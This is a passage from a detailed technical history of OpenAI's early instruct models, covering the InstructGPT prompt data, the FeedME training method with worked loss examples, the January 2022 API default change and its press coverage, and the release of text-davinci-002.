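How people wrote prompts depended on the model they had picked. Anyone who selected a model with "instruct" in its name had good reason to type an instruction. Base GPT-3 prompts contained few instructions, but this is weak evidence that people didn't want to give them, since they had probably found that instructions didn't work well. Neither set of prompts shows what customers would have typed if both styles had worked equally well.

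The absence of production traffic matters more for the use-case shares. Suppose a company tries 20 story prompts in the Playground, then launches an application that classifies 10,000 tweets a day, each preceded by the same long instruction. OpenAI's data would contain the 20 stories and none of the tweets. Even if OpenAI had included production traffic, its filter for prompts with a shared beginning would have cut the tweets to one or a handful, and the cap would have limited whatever remained. The 3.5% share for classification is therefore best read as its share of the different things people tried in the Playground, and its share of the API's paid use could have been far higher.

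For most of the project, OpenAI selected customers from a waitlist. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the waitlist's "initial seeds" were OpenAI employees, which biased it toward the company's own networks. These customers may have been more interested than ordinary businesses in exploring what a language model could write. Many were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from the customers' own. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible.

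Finally, the labelers who judged the answers hadn't written the prompts, so a labeler who saw "The name of the next Star Wars movie is" had to guess whether the customer wanted a fact, an invented title or the rest of an article. For borderline cases, OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations suggested that labelers ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". That standard is sensible for a product, but it favors models that behave like assistants. It also applied to the base GPT-3 prompts, so the preference results on those prompts are weaker evidence than they first appear.

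Many customers had probably been using elaborate prompts to get simple tasks done and were glad to drop them. The prompts are better evidence for this than the labelers' preferences, because the workarounds are visible in the text. How common such customers were is much less certain. The InstructGPT paper doesn't report which models customers chose for their finished applications when both kinds were available, which would be a direct test.

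### A comparison with ChatGPT use in 2025

OpenAI published a much larger study of usage in September 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, and 49% of messages were "Asking", 40% "Doing" and 11% "Expressing".

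Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means requesting an output such as an email or some code, and Expressing covers messages that do neither. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used the same three categories, also counted extracting names and dates from a text as Doing.

Generation, rewriting, summarization, classification and extraction fit best under Doing, and together made up 61.8% of the early instruct prompts. Asking, which covers both kinds of question answering, made up 26.2% even with all brainstorming included. Chat and "other" can't be assigned. On this rough mapping, people mainly asked the early instruct models to produce things, while ChatGPT users more often wanted to find something out.

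Much of that difference could be due to who was using the models. The early customers were largely developers and businesses, whereas the 2025 study covered only consumer plans for a product with 700 million weekly users. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that Doing accounted for 56% of work-related ChatGPT messages, which is fairly close to the early figure. ChatGPT was also more capable, so people had more reason to trust its answers to factual questions.

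UNU also reported that two thirds of ChatGPT writing requests involved changing text the user had supplied. In the early data, generation was almost seven times as common as rewriting. Different labeling may explain part of this contrast, since Ouyang and colleagues classified a request to turn bullet points into an email reply as generation.

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% over the period they studied.

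## text-davinci-001: training on demonstrations and top-rated samples

When OpenAI trained davinci-instruct-beta, it had little data except demonstrations, which are answers written by labelers. A year later, it also had many answers from its own models, along with labelers' ratings of them. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001, released around 27 January 2022, on both demonstrations and the top-rated model answers.

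OpenAI called this method FeedME and defined it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduced that definition from OpenAI's model index for text-davinci-002, and the index described text-davinci-001 in the same words. The name is short for "Feedback Made Easy", according to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023).

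That sentence is most of what OpenAI disclosed. In January 2022, it said that the deployed models had been trained on the same human feedback data as its research models, and promised to describe the training method in a forthcoming publication. The InstructGPT paper's list of open questions includes "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data", which sounds a lot like FeedME. (Behavior cloning is training a model to imitate examples.) But the paper presents this as an idea to explore, and doesn't connect it to the models that customers were already using.

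### From rated answers to training examples

The definition implies a fairly simple procedure. OpenAI collects answers to prompts from one or more existing models, and labelers rate each answer from 1 to 7. OpenAI then fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations and every answer that scored 7, paired with its prompt.

OpenAI had already used a seven-point scale in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, where labelers rated summaries of news articles. In the InstructGPT project, labelers gave an overall rating and also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts. FeedME's definition mentions only the overall rating, so an answer with an invented fact could presumably be used for training if the labeler missed it or didn't mind.

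FeedME selects every model answer rated 7, rather than the best answer to each prompt. Four excellent answers to the same prompt would all go into the training set, while the best of four poor answers would be left out.

Each score of 7 probably came from a single labeler. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money, even though labelers often disagreed. If OpenAI collected these ratings the same way, a generous labeler could have let quite a few mediocre answers into the training data.

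Let $D_{\text{demo}}$ be the demonstrations and $D_7$ the samples that scored 7. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{FeedME}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{demo}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \sum_{(x,y) \in D_7} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is the ordinary supervised loss on a larger set of examples. It treats a top-rated sample exactly like a demonstration, although OpenAI may have given the two sets different weights.

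Adding samples is attractive because judging an answer usually takes less work than writing one. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a similar method, notes that good instruction data is often more expensive to collect at scale than human comparisons. OpenAI was collecting judgments of model outputs anyway, to train its reward models.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI draws four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and labelers give 10% of the 4,000 answers a score of 7. Those 400 answers go into the training set. If OpenAI adds 600 demonstrations, the model trains on 1,000 examples, 40% of which came from other models.

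The remaining 3,600 answers took just as long to read but are not used in training. An answer that scored 6 because it left out one detail is discarded along with one that scored 1 because it ignored the request. Training a reward model would use more of the information from the same amount of labeling work. If the labelers had ranked the four answers to each prompt, each ranking would give six pairs, or up to 6,000 comparisons across the 1,000 prompts, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily.

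The 400 answers are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the prompts. Suppose 200 of the prompts are easy for the existing models and 800 are hard:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 200 | 800 |
| Answers that labelers rate | 800 | 3,200 |
| Chance that an answer scores 7 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Answers kept | 320 | 80 |
| Prompts with at least one kept answer | About 174 | About 77 |

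Four fifths of the kept answers come from the easy prompts, which are a fifth of the total. About three quarters of all prompts have no kept answer.

text-davinci-001's training data probably leaned the same way, towards requests that earlier models could already handle. This is an inference, since OpenAI published nothing about which prompts the top-rated samples answered. But the problem is a general one. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that a training method that uses only good answers may find few of them for challenging problems. If the bias was strong, the samples would mainly have made the model more consistent at things earlier models did well some of the time.

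OpenAI could have reduced the bias by drawing more answers to the hard prompts or by keeping only one answer to each easy prompt. The demonstrations would also have helped, because a labeler can write a good answer to a prompt that no existing model answers well.

### How PPO differs

FeedME's training set is complete before training starts, while PPO trains the model on new answers it generates during training. If a model starts adding a pointless apology to its answers under PPO, those apologies appear in the next batch, and the reward model can give them a low score. A FeedME model that starts doing the same gets no correction until OpenAI collects new ratings and trains another model.

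FeedME also has no reward model to score answers during training, so unlike PPO, it can learn only from samples a person has read. Mukobi and colleagues consider the main strength of RLHF to be that a reward model extends a limited number of human judgments to answers nobody has read. But FeedME largely avoids the risk that a model will exploit a reward model's mistakes, although labelers can also give a 7 to an answer that merely sounds good.

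PPO uses an additional network, called a value function, to estimate the expected score. It makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and answers that fall short less likely. FeedME does not directly make bad answers less likely. A bad answer can still lose probability because the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1, but it may gain probability if it starts with the same words as a good answer or has a similar style.

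PPO also limits how far it moves on the strength of any one batch. Le Roux and colleagues write its objective, for whole answers, as

$$E_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\min\big(\rho(y)R(y),\ \text{clip}(\rho(y), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,R(y)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answers, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $R$ is the reward, which is positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the PPO objective doesn't improve when a good answer's probability rises above 1.2 times its value under $\mu$, or when a bad answer's falls below 0.8 times that value, so further progress requires new answers. The FeedME loss has no such limit, so raising the probability of any example continues to lower the loss throughout training.

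OpenAI hasn't said why it sold FeedME models even though its labelers preferred the PPO models to those trained on demonstrations alone. One possible reason is that PPO is hard to run reliably. When Mukobi and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, 37% of their RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85% of runs using their supervised alternative. They were an academic group using a modified open-source implementation, and OpenAI clearly could get PPO to work, but it might reasonably have preferred a more reliable method for updating a commercial product.

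### The resemblance to reinforcement learning

The difference between the methods is smaller than it looks for a single training step. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward of a model's answers. In the standard form given by *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), the gradient, or direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = E_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

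Now let the reward $r$ be 1 if a labeler gives the answer a 7 and 0 otherwise. Answers with a reward of 0 drop out. In the invented example, the estimate of the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{4000} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_7} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with the 400 kept answers in the sum. The samples' part of the FeedME loss has the same gradient apart from the constant and the sign, and since training moves against the gradient of a loss, both methods take their first step in the same direction.

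This holds only if the model being trained wrote the 4,000 answers itself. Even then, the first step changes the model's probabilities, so the formula requires new answers and new ratings before the second step, whereas FeedME keeps using the old ones.

In another invented example, a model answers a prompt with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Labelers give A a 7 in 10% of cases and B a 7 in 40% of cases. Of all answers, 8% are A with a 7 and 8% are B with a 7, so the answers kept for training are half A and half B. A model that imitates them perfectly will write each answer half the time, and more training on the same set won't change that. If OpenAI instead drew fresh answers from the new model and had them rated, B's share of the kept answers would rise to 80%, then to 94% after another round of training and rating. Reinforcement learning also shifts the model towards B, although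 PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model would keep it from writing only B.

FeedME might have gone through similar rounds over a longer period. If OpenAI used samples from one FeedME model to train the next, each successive model would have been more likely to give the kinds of answers labelers liked best. It's unknown whether OpenAI did this.

It also matters that bad answers have a reward of 0 and not −1. Le Roux and colleagues work out what happens when training on a fixed set of answers gives the good ones $T^+$ a reward of 1 and the bad ones $T^-$ a reward of −1. The quantity to maximize is

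$$\sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \; - \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y) \log \pi(y).$$

The second sum has no upper limit. As a bad answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so training can always increase the sum by lowering the probability further, which eventually ruins the model. Fresh samples avoid this problem because a model rarely generates an answer that has become very unlikely. Dropping bad answers also avoids it, which is a good reason to leave them out when FeedME uses a fixed set of samples.

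Dropping the bad answers also discards information that could improve the model. Le Roux and colleagues developed a method that keeps them but reduces their influence as the model becomes less likely to produce them. On mathematics problems, training on good and bad answers together raised accuracy and made better use of the same data. A program can check the answers to those problems, so the result doesn't show how much dropping bad answers hurt FeedME on requests for stories or advertisements.

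*RL in Name Only* (2025) finds the same resemblance in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models that draws several answers to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. If an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and every token in an answer gets equal credit for the result, GRPO comes close to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers. Unlike FeedME, though, GRPO also learns from the wrong answers.

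### Which models wrote the samples

When someone asked online which models had written the samples used in FeedME, Jan Leike replied that they were from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few, if any, from base models. Leike was describing the method in general and didn't mention text-davinci-001. Leike also didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, which could have learned from demonstrations alone, from an earlier round of FeedME, or through RLHF.

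There is some reason to think that RLHF models generated some of the top-rated samples. OpenAI used the same human feedback data for the deployed models and the research models, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that some of the outputs in their comparison data came from PPO models. If OpenAI picked the top-rated samples from that data, some of them probably came from PPO models too, unless it deliberately excluded those models' outputs.

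The filter would have increased their share. Suppose PPO models wrote 10% of the rated answers and scored 7 twice as often as the other models. They would then account for about 18% of the kept samples. (These numbers are invented too, but labelers did prefer the PPO models' answers overall.)

In that case, text-davinci-001 would still have had only supervised training, but it could have copied some habits from a model that had learned them by optimizing for a reward model's scores. A researcher who found such a habit in text-davinci-001 couldn't tell from its training method alone where the habit came from.

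Even then, PPO and FeedME would differ because a PPO model's own answers affect what it learns next, so a small quirk that scores well can grow during training. A FeedME model's answers don't affect its training data, so it copies a quirk roughly as often as the quirk appears in its examples.

### What OpenAI didn't publish

OpenAI didn't say how many examples it trained text-davinci-001 on, how many of them were model samples, or how many answers it sampled for each prompt. It also didn't publish the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, or whether training started from base davinci or from an earlier instruct model.

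The InstructGPT paper allows a rough guess at the number of top-rated samples. Its reward models were trained on about 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each, or 132,000 to 297,000 answers in total. If labelers had rated all of them and 10% had scored 7, OpenAI would have had roughly 13,000 to 30,000 top-rated samples, compared with about 13,000 demonstrations. The 10% is only an assumption. At 2%, the samples would have been a modest supplement to the demonstrations, and at 30% they would have made up most of the training set.

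Later papers describe FeedME in different ways. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) mentions only the highly rated samples, not the demonstrations. Mukobi and colleagues trained a model they called FeedME on the preferred answers from 49,516 pairs. This standard is looser than OpenAI's because the better of two bad answers qualifies, so results for their model may not apply to text-davinci-001.

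### The smaller 001 models

The 001 generation added babbage and ada to the existing curie and davinci sizes. The model index listed text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 as FeedME models, but had no entry for text-ada-001.

McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless treated all four as one FeedME series, and Scheurer and colleagues included ada among the FeedME models they tested. The shared naming pattern makes this a natural assumption, but both groups cited OpenAI's documentation for the method, and the index does not cover ada. It is also unknown whether the smaller models learned from samples from models their own size or from answers written by a davinci-sized model.

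Scheurer and colleagues tested whether the models could follow a correction. In each prompt, they gave the model a sentence with up to ten offensive words and asked it to remove up to three specific ones. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

| | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |
| 001 model | 1.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 35.8% |

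Performance depended heavily on model size and hardly at all on the additional training. The 001 versions of curie and davinci did slightly worse than their base models, though the gap for davinci is small enough to be chance. The 001 models may have lost points under exact matching if they tidied up the rest of the sentence. But the results fit OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, since the additional training didn't enable the small models to do the task.

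### Rejection sampling in later training

Sampling answers, discarding the weaker ones and fine-tuning on the rest is now usually called rejection sampling. The term comes from statistics, where it means sampling from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws. The idea is older than FeedME. Among their open questions, Ouyang and colleagues mention expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a system searches for good solutions and then learns to imitate them.

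Later methods differed from FeedME mainly in how they filtered samples. In SuperHF, a language model writes 16 answers, a reward model picks the best, and the language model takes one training step towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No person reads the answers, so the process can repeat for any number of rounds. Using a reward model also brings back the risk that the language model will learn to exploit it, which is why Mukobi and colleagues included the penalty.

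Scheurer and colleagues used text-davinci-001 both to generate training data and to filter it. The model summarized Reddit posts, people wrote comments on the summaries, and the model then wrote five revisions of each summary. To choose among them, the researchers asked the model whether each revision had taken the comment into account, and picked the one for which "Yes" was most probable. They then fine-tuned base davinci on the chosen revisions. Human evaluators preferred the chosen revision to a random one 56% of the time. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, so the model was a fairly weak filter.

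By 2025, rejection sampling and similar methods often came before reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes supervised fine-tuning as a common "cold start" that gives a model basic skills before reinforcement learning. Some of the projects it covers get their examples from a stronger model, while others repeatedly fine-tune a model on data it produced itself.

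*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a Korean reasoning model, describes a similar filter at the same stage. The developers checked whether mathematics answers had the right format and whether code compiled. For data that didn't involve reasoning, another language model scored each example for helpfulness and safety, and the developers removed those with low scores. This resembles FeedME with a model replacing the labeler, except that the examples came from various open and in-house sources and weren't necessarily the trained model's own answers.

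*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) also uses the method in robotics, as a baseline for a different technique. The researchers had a robot-control model attempt each task 30 times in simulation, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on the successful attempts. Success in a simulator is a much clearer standard than a labeler's rating of 7, but if the model failed a task all 30 times, there would be no examples to train on.

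## January 2022: the instruct models become the API default

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made its instruct models the default on the API. It announced the change in the same post that summarized its InstructGPT research, and Axios reported that OpenAI had put the InstructGPT paper on its website that day. Most of the press treated the product change and the research as one story, although the experiments were on other models.

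### What changed for developers

OpenAI didn't name the new default model, which was probably text-davinci-001, or list any steps for developers to take. The base models stayed available. Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI’s answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) reported that OpenAI would recommend InstructGPT but keep offering GPT-3.

Most existing applications probably needed no changes. The base model was still named "davinci" when OpenAI later announced that it would retire these models. Applications that used that name were due to move to a replacement in January 2024. A program that requested davinci in 2021 should therefore have kept getting base GPT-3 after the default changed. "Default" may have meant little more than the model that the Playground preselected and the documentation recommended, which would have mattered most to new customers.

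To switch an existing application, developers had to request a different model, and they had a reason to rewrite their prompts too. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes that models that follow instructions need fewer examples in the prompt, which leaves more space for other text. For example, replacing ten 100-token worked examples with a 20-token instruction would free 980 tokens, nearly half of GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. This would only help if the model did the task equally well without the examples, so developers still had to test the new prompt.

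### "Overwhelmingly positive feedback"

OpenAI gave customer feedback as a reason for making the instruct series the default. In an update reproduced in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*, it called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive" but didn't say how many customers had responded, what it had asked them, or how many had disagreed. In its March 2022 post on lessons learned, OpenAI wrote that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" the InstructGPT models to base GPT-3, again without giving a figure.

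The one usage figure from the time comes from VentureBeat, which had interviewed Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It reported that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before it became the default. This is better evidence than the feedback, because customers had to choose these models over the default. The figure presumably also includes finished applications, unlike the Playground prompts in the InstructGPT paper.

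The traffic figure is still hard to interpret because "traffic" could mean requests or tokens, and a few large customers could account for much of either. VentureBeat also described the earlier release as a pilot with select customers. If many customers had no access, half of all traffic would imply a strong preference among those who did.

Some of the customers behind the other half of the traffic may have stayed with base GPT-3 because their applications already worked with carefully built prompts, not because they preferred the model. Others may have been using customized versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering in late 2021. The feedback could have been "overwhelmingly positive", but the traffic figure alone doesn't establish that.

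### The footnote on the deployed models

The main text of the announcement described RLHF as the technique OpenAI used "to make our models safer, more helpful, and more aligned". It then gave results for the resulting InstructGPT models, and in the next paragraph called "these InstructGPT models" the new default. Only the footnote indicated that the default models used a "similar but slightly different training method".

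Axios reported that the InstructGPT paper was already on the company's website. If so, the forthcoming publication promised in OpenAI's footnote was presumably something else. The method turned out to be FeedME, which OpenAI defined in its model index late that year.

The deployed and research models shared the same human feedback data, which is a reason to expect some similar behavior. But OpenAI didn't identify any of the models behind the announcement's results as one customers could call. In its March post, OpenAI said it had checked InstructGPT for safety problems before deployment, but it didn't publish the results or specify which versions it had checked.

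### Which results could carry over

The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is the finding most likely to apply to the new default, at least for models of the same size. Labelers preferred even the research models trained on demonstrations alone to plain GPT-3, and adding top-rated samples seems unlikely to have reversed that. The size of the advantage is less certain, because OpenAI's headline result, that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, came from a model that was trained differently from the new default and was probably a very different size.

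OpenAI's evidence that the models suited people other than its own labelers may also carry over, because part of it concerned the data and not the final training method. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on. The labelers' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, which is useful for any method that learns from them. But all the labelers had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

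The deployed models may well have become more truthful too, but by an unknown amount. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should stick to the supplied text, the research models' answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeler who noticed invented information would probably have withheld a 7, so FeedME's filter should have removed some of these answers.

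The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but called the improvements "small but significant" in their results section. The smallest PPO-ptx model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labelers preferred this same PPO-ptx model to the largest GPT-3, so labelers can prefer a model overall even if it hasn't become more truthful on this test.

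OpenAI's toxicity claim held for prompts that asked for a respectful answer, where the research models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, their models' outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Plausibly, the training had made the models more responsive to requests of either kind. A supervised model that follows instructions might behave similarly, but OpenAI didn't report this test for the deployed models.

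OpenAI claimed no improvement on bias. Ouyang and colleagues measured it with pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun. If a model gives one sentence a share $p$ of the pair's total probability, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A model with no preference has $p = 0.5$ and an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. If it puts 90% probability on one sentence, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, which counts as more bias. The PPO-ptx model scored about the same as GPT-3, and worse when asked to be respectful. But entropy is the same whether the model favors the stereotyped sentence or the other one, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become more prejudiced or just more certain.

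OpenAI's claim that it didn't "have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities" is the least likely to carry over to the API models. The researchers had recovered most of PPO's losses on academic benchmarks by mixing in GPT-3's original training text, a method called PPO-ptx. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it never fully restored performance on the two reading-comprehension tests they used. OpenAI doesn't mention original training text in its definition of FeedME. Supervised training may have caused a smaller loss to begin with, but the PPO-ptx results don't show whether it did.

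OpenAI's wording was too strong even for the research models. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on translation and both reading-comprehension tests.

### The limits OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI wrote that its InstructGPT models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe". They still invented facts, produced toxic or biased text, and sometimes generated sexual or violent content unprompted. On its customers' prompts, OpenAI found that the models were not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups, or encouragement of abuse, although all of these were rare for both InstructGPT and GPT-3.

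Following instructions also made the models easier to misuse. One of OpenAI's examples was a request for help breaking into a neighbor's house, and Voicebot's *OpenAI Debuts New GPT-3 Model to ‘Align’ With Human Intent* (2022) noted that the model had responded with a detailed plan. OpenAI wrote that models would need to refuse some requests, and that getting them to do so reliably was an open research problem. Meanwhile, it would rely on reviewing applications before launch, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse. The deployed models very likely could not refuse reliably either, since OpenAI had asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data.

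Some of the mistakes were less serious. When researchers asked the largest PPO-ptx model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories, some attributed to experts, with a caveat that there was no hard scientific evidence for them. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few questions with false premises, and that labelers had rewarded hedging because the instructions encouraged humility. Both problems start in the data, so the deployed models could have had them too.

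OpenAI also warned that the models reflected the preferences of the labelers, the researchers who instructed them, and to some extent the customers who supplied prompts. Because the training was in English, OpenAI expected the models to be biased towards the values of English-speaking people. It added that average preferences could be the wrong target for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, because that group's preferences should count for more.

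VentureBeat objected that the researchers hadn't investigated how labelers might have introduced bias. It pointed to research in which annotators from different backgrounds judged toxicity differently, and the average annotator was likely to mark phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. OpenAI had tested its models with additional labelers, but it had recruited them through the same two companies, so agreement between the two groups doesn't rule out a shared bias.

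### How the press described the training

Axios wrote that people had annotated and rated the models' responses to signal what humans wanted. This description is accurate for both the research models and the deployed ones because it doesn't specify how OpenAI used the ratings.

Most other outlets were more specific and attributed the research method to the product. VentureBeat described the reward model and called the technique RLHF. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* listed supervised training, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as the three steps behind the models, then reported that the models were the new default. Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had used well-rated responses to train InstructGPT "via a reinforcement learning algorithm". Training on well-rated responses is close to FeedME, but reinforcement learning was the method used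 for the research models. None of these articles mentioned the footnote.

Several reporters also confused the models' sizes. In the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) described InstructGPT as having some 1.5 billion variables and GPT-3 as the larger alternative for customers who wanted it. Tech Brew called InstructGPT 100 times smaller than GPT-3, and Voicebot thought the new default cost less because it had fewer parameters. All three apparently mistook the small research model in the headline result for the product. Judging by its name, text-davinci-001 was as large as davinci.

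These mistakes were understandable given how OpenAI had written the announcement, and they also affected how an outside expert judged its significance. Connor Leahy, a cofounder of EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that InstructGPT was interesting as "one of the first applications of RLHF to an actual consumer-facing thing". That was a reasonable conclusion from the announcement's main text, but the models customers were using had been trained with supervised learning instead.

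### Alignment research in a product

OpenAI said the release was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It had worked for several years on this research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. It cited its work on learning from human preferences, first published in 2017, and later projects on summarizing text and whole books. Researchers had initially developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, but the API had paying customers. Kahn described it as OpenAI's only commercial product.

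OpenAI later wrote that it had originally built the InstructGPT models to make progress on long-term alignment problems, not for commercial reasons. Ouyang and colleagues described the project as the alignment team's work and argued that customers' use of such models gave researchers practical feedback that theory and small experiments couldn't provide.

OpenAI acknowledged that companies often fine-tune models on human data before selling them. It considered its own purpose new because those companies usually want good performance on one use case, whereas OpenAI wanted a general-purpose model to do what its users intended. By that standard, the deployed instruct models qualify as an application of alignment research, but not as a commercial test of RLHF, the method the announcement emphasized. If the deployed models count, the first application was the January 2021 beta.

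### The argument about adoption

OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave as people intend. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers and customers may avoid an alignment method with a high tax, because a less aligned model would be better at tasks they care about. Their larger worry was that the same incentive would apply to future, much more capable systems. They therefore saw their success in reducing the benchmark losses as good news for RLHF.

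Leike expanded on this in a later essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which separates lost performance from the cost of development and the delay before release. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. His figure is higher than OpenAI's figure for computing power alone, which was under 2%, because it includes staff, labelers and infrastructure. The work had taken about nine months, though by the time of the essay OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

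Leike proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing it takes to make up for it. Suppose an aligned model matches the original only if it writes $n$ answers and keeps the best, and this is necessary for a fraction $f$ of tasks. The extra computing, relative to one answer per task, is

$$\text{tax} = f(n-1).$$

Writing two answers for every task gives a tax of 100%. Leike calculated a tax of 40% for writing four answers on a tenth of tasks, but by this definition it should be 30%, since the original model also has to write one answer.

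Leike argued that in a competitive market, a company whose model carried even a 10% tax could eventually lose many customers, because switching between API models is easy. In January 2022, OpenAI's customers could go back to base GPT-3 without changing suppliers, simply by requesting a different model, so a serious loss of performance on their own tasks should have led some of them to switch.

The reported traffic suggests that many customers found the instruct models worth using, regardless of their benchmark scores. Sutskever drew a broader conclusion, telling VentureBeat that from a market perspective "the safer, more aligned models" were doing much better. But the instruct models were an easy case for that argument, because the change that made them more aligned also made them more convenient. Customers wanted models that followed instructions, and OpenAI had done little to make these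 models refuse requests.

OpenAI acknowledged in March 2022 that safety and usefulness wouldn't always go together. More powerful systems might take longer to evaluate, which would delay profits, and automated copywriting could help people who sell content while making online information worse. Leike gave DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as an example of a harder case. It launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and these blocked some legitimate uses. Both competitors were more widely adopted, although Leike cautioned that the products also differed in other ways.

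## text-davinci-002: a different base model under the same naming scheme

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022, less than two months after making the instruct models the API default. It used a different base model from text-davinci-001, although its name suggested an improved version of the same model. A better score for text-davinci-002 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had become better at training models to follow instructions.

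### What was new for customers

OpenAI presented text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 together as new versions of GPT-3 and Codex, its line of models for writing code. One early user dated the release to 15 March 2022 in a forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*.

The main new feature of text-davinci-002 was insertion. An ordinary completion depends only on the text before it, but customers could now also supply the text that should come after it. In OpenAI's example, the model had to write the first section of an outline, and its text led into the second section when it received both headings but not when it received only the first. OpenAI had originally developed insertion for programmers, who often add code in the middle of a file, and GitHub was already piloting it in its coding assistant, Copilot.

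OpenAI also launched an "edits" function, which took text and an instruction for changing it, and ran on separate models, text-davinci-edit-001 and code-davinci-edit-001. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, many users were delighted, but one who asked for miles to be replaced with kilometers got the kilometers in parentheses after the miles. Another asked for a Spanish translation and got the original text back, with a translation of the instruction at the end.

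text-davinci-002 cost the same as earlier davinci models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, which covers the versions Microsoft offered through its cloud service, lists two further changes. The maximum request was 4,097 tokens, compared with 2,049 for davinci, and the training data ran to June 2021 instead of October 2019.

The newer data covered the Covid pandemic. A customer in the forum thread noticed this and asked whether the model still had 175 billion parameters. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf confirmed the additional data but declined to give the size of the data set and didn't address the number of parameters. Attentive customers could therefore tell in spring 2022 that the training data had changed, but not whether OpenAI had trained the old davinci further or built a new model.

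### The new base

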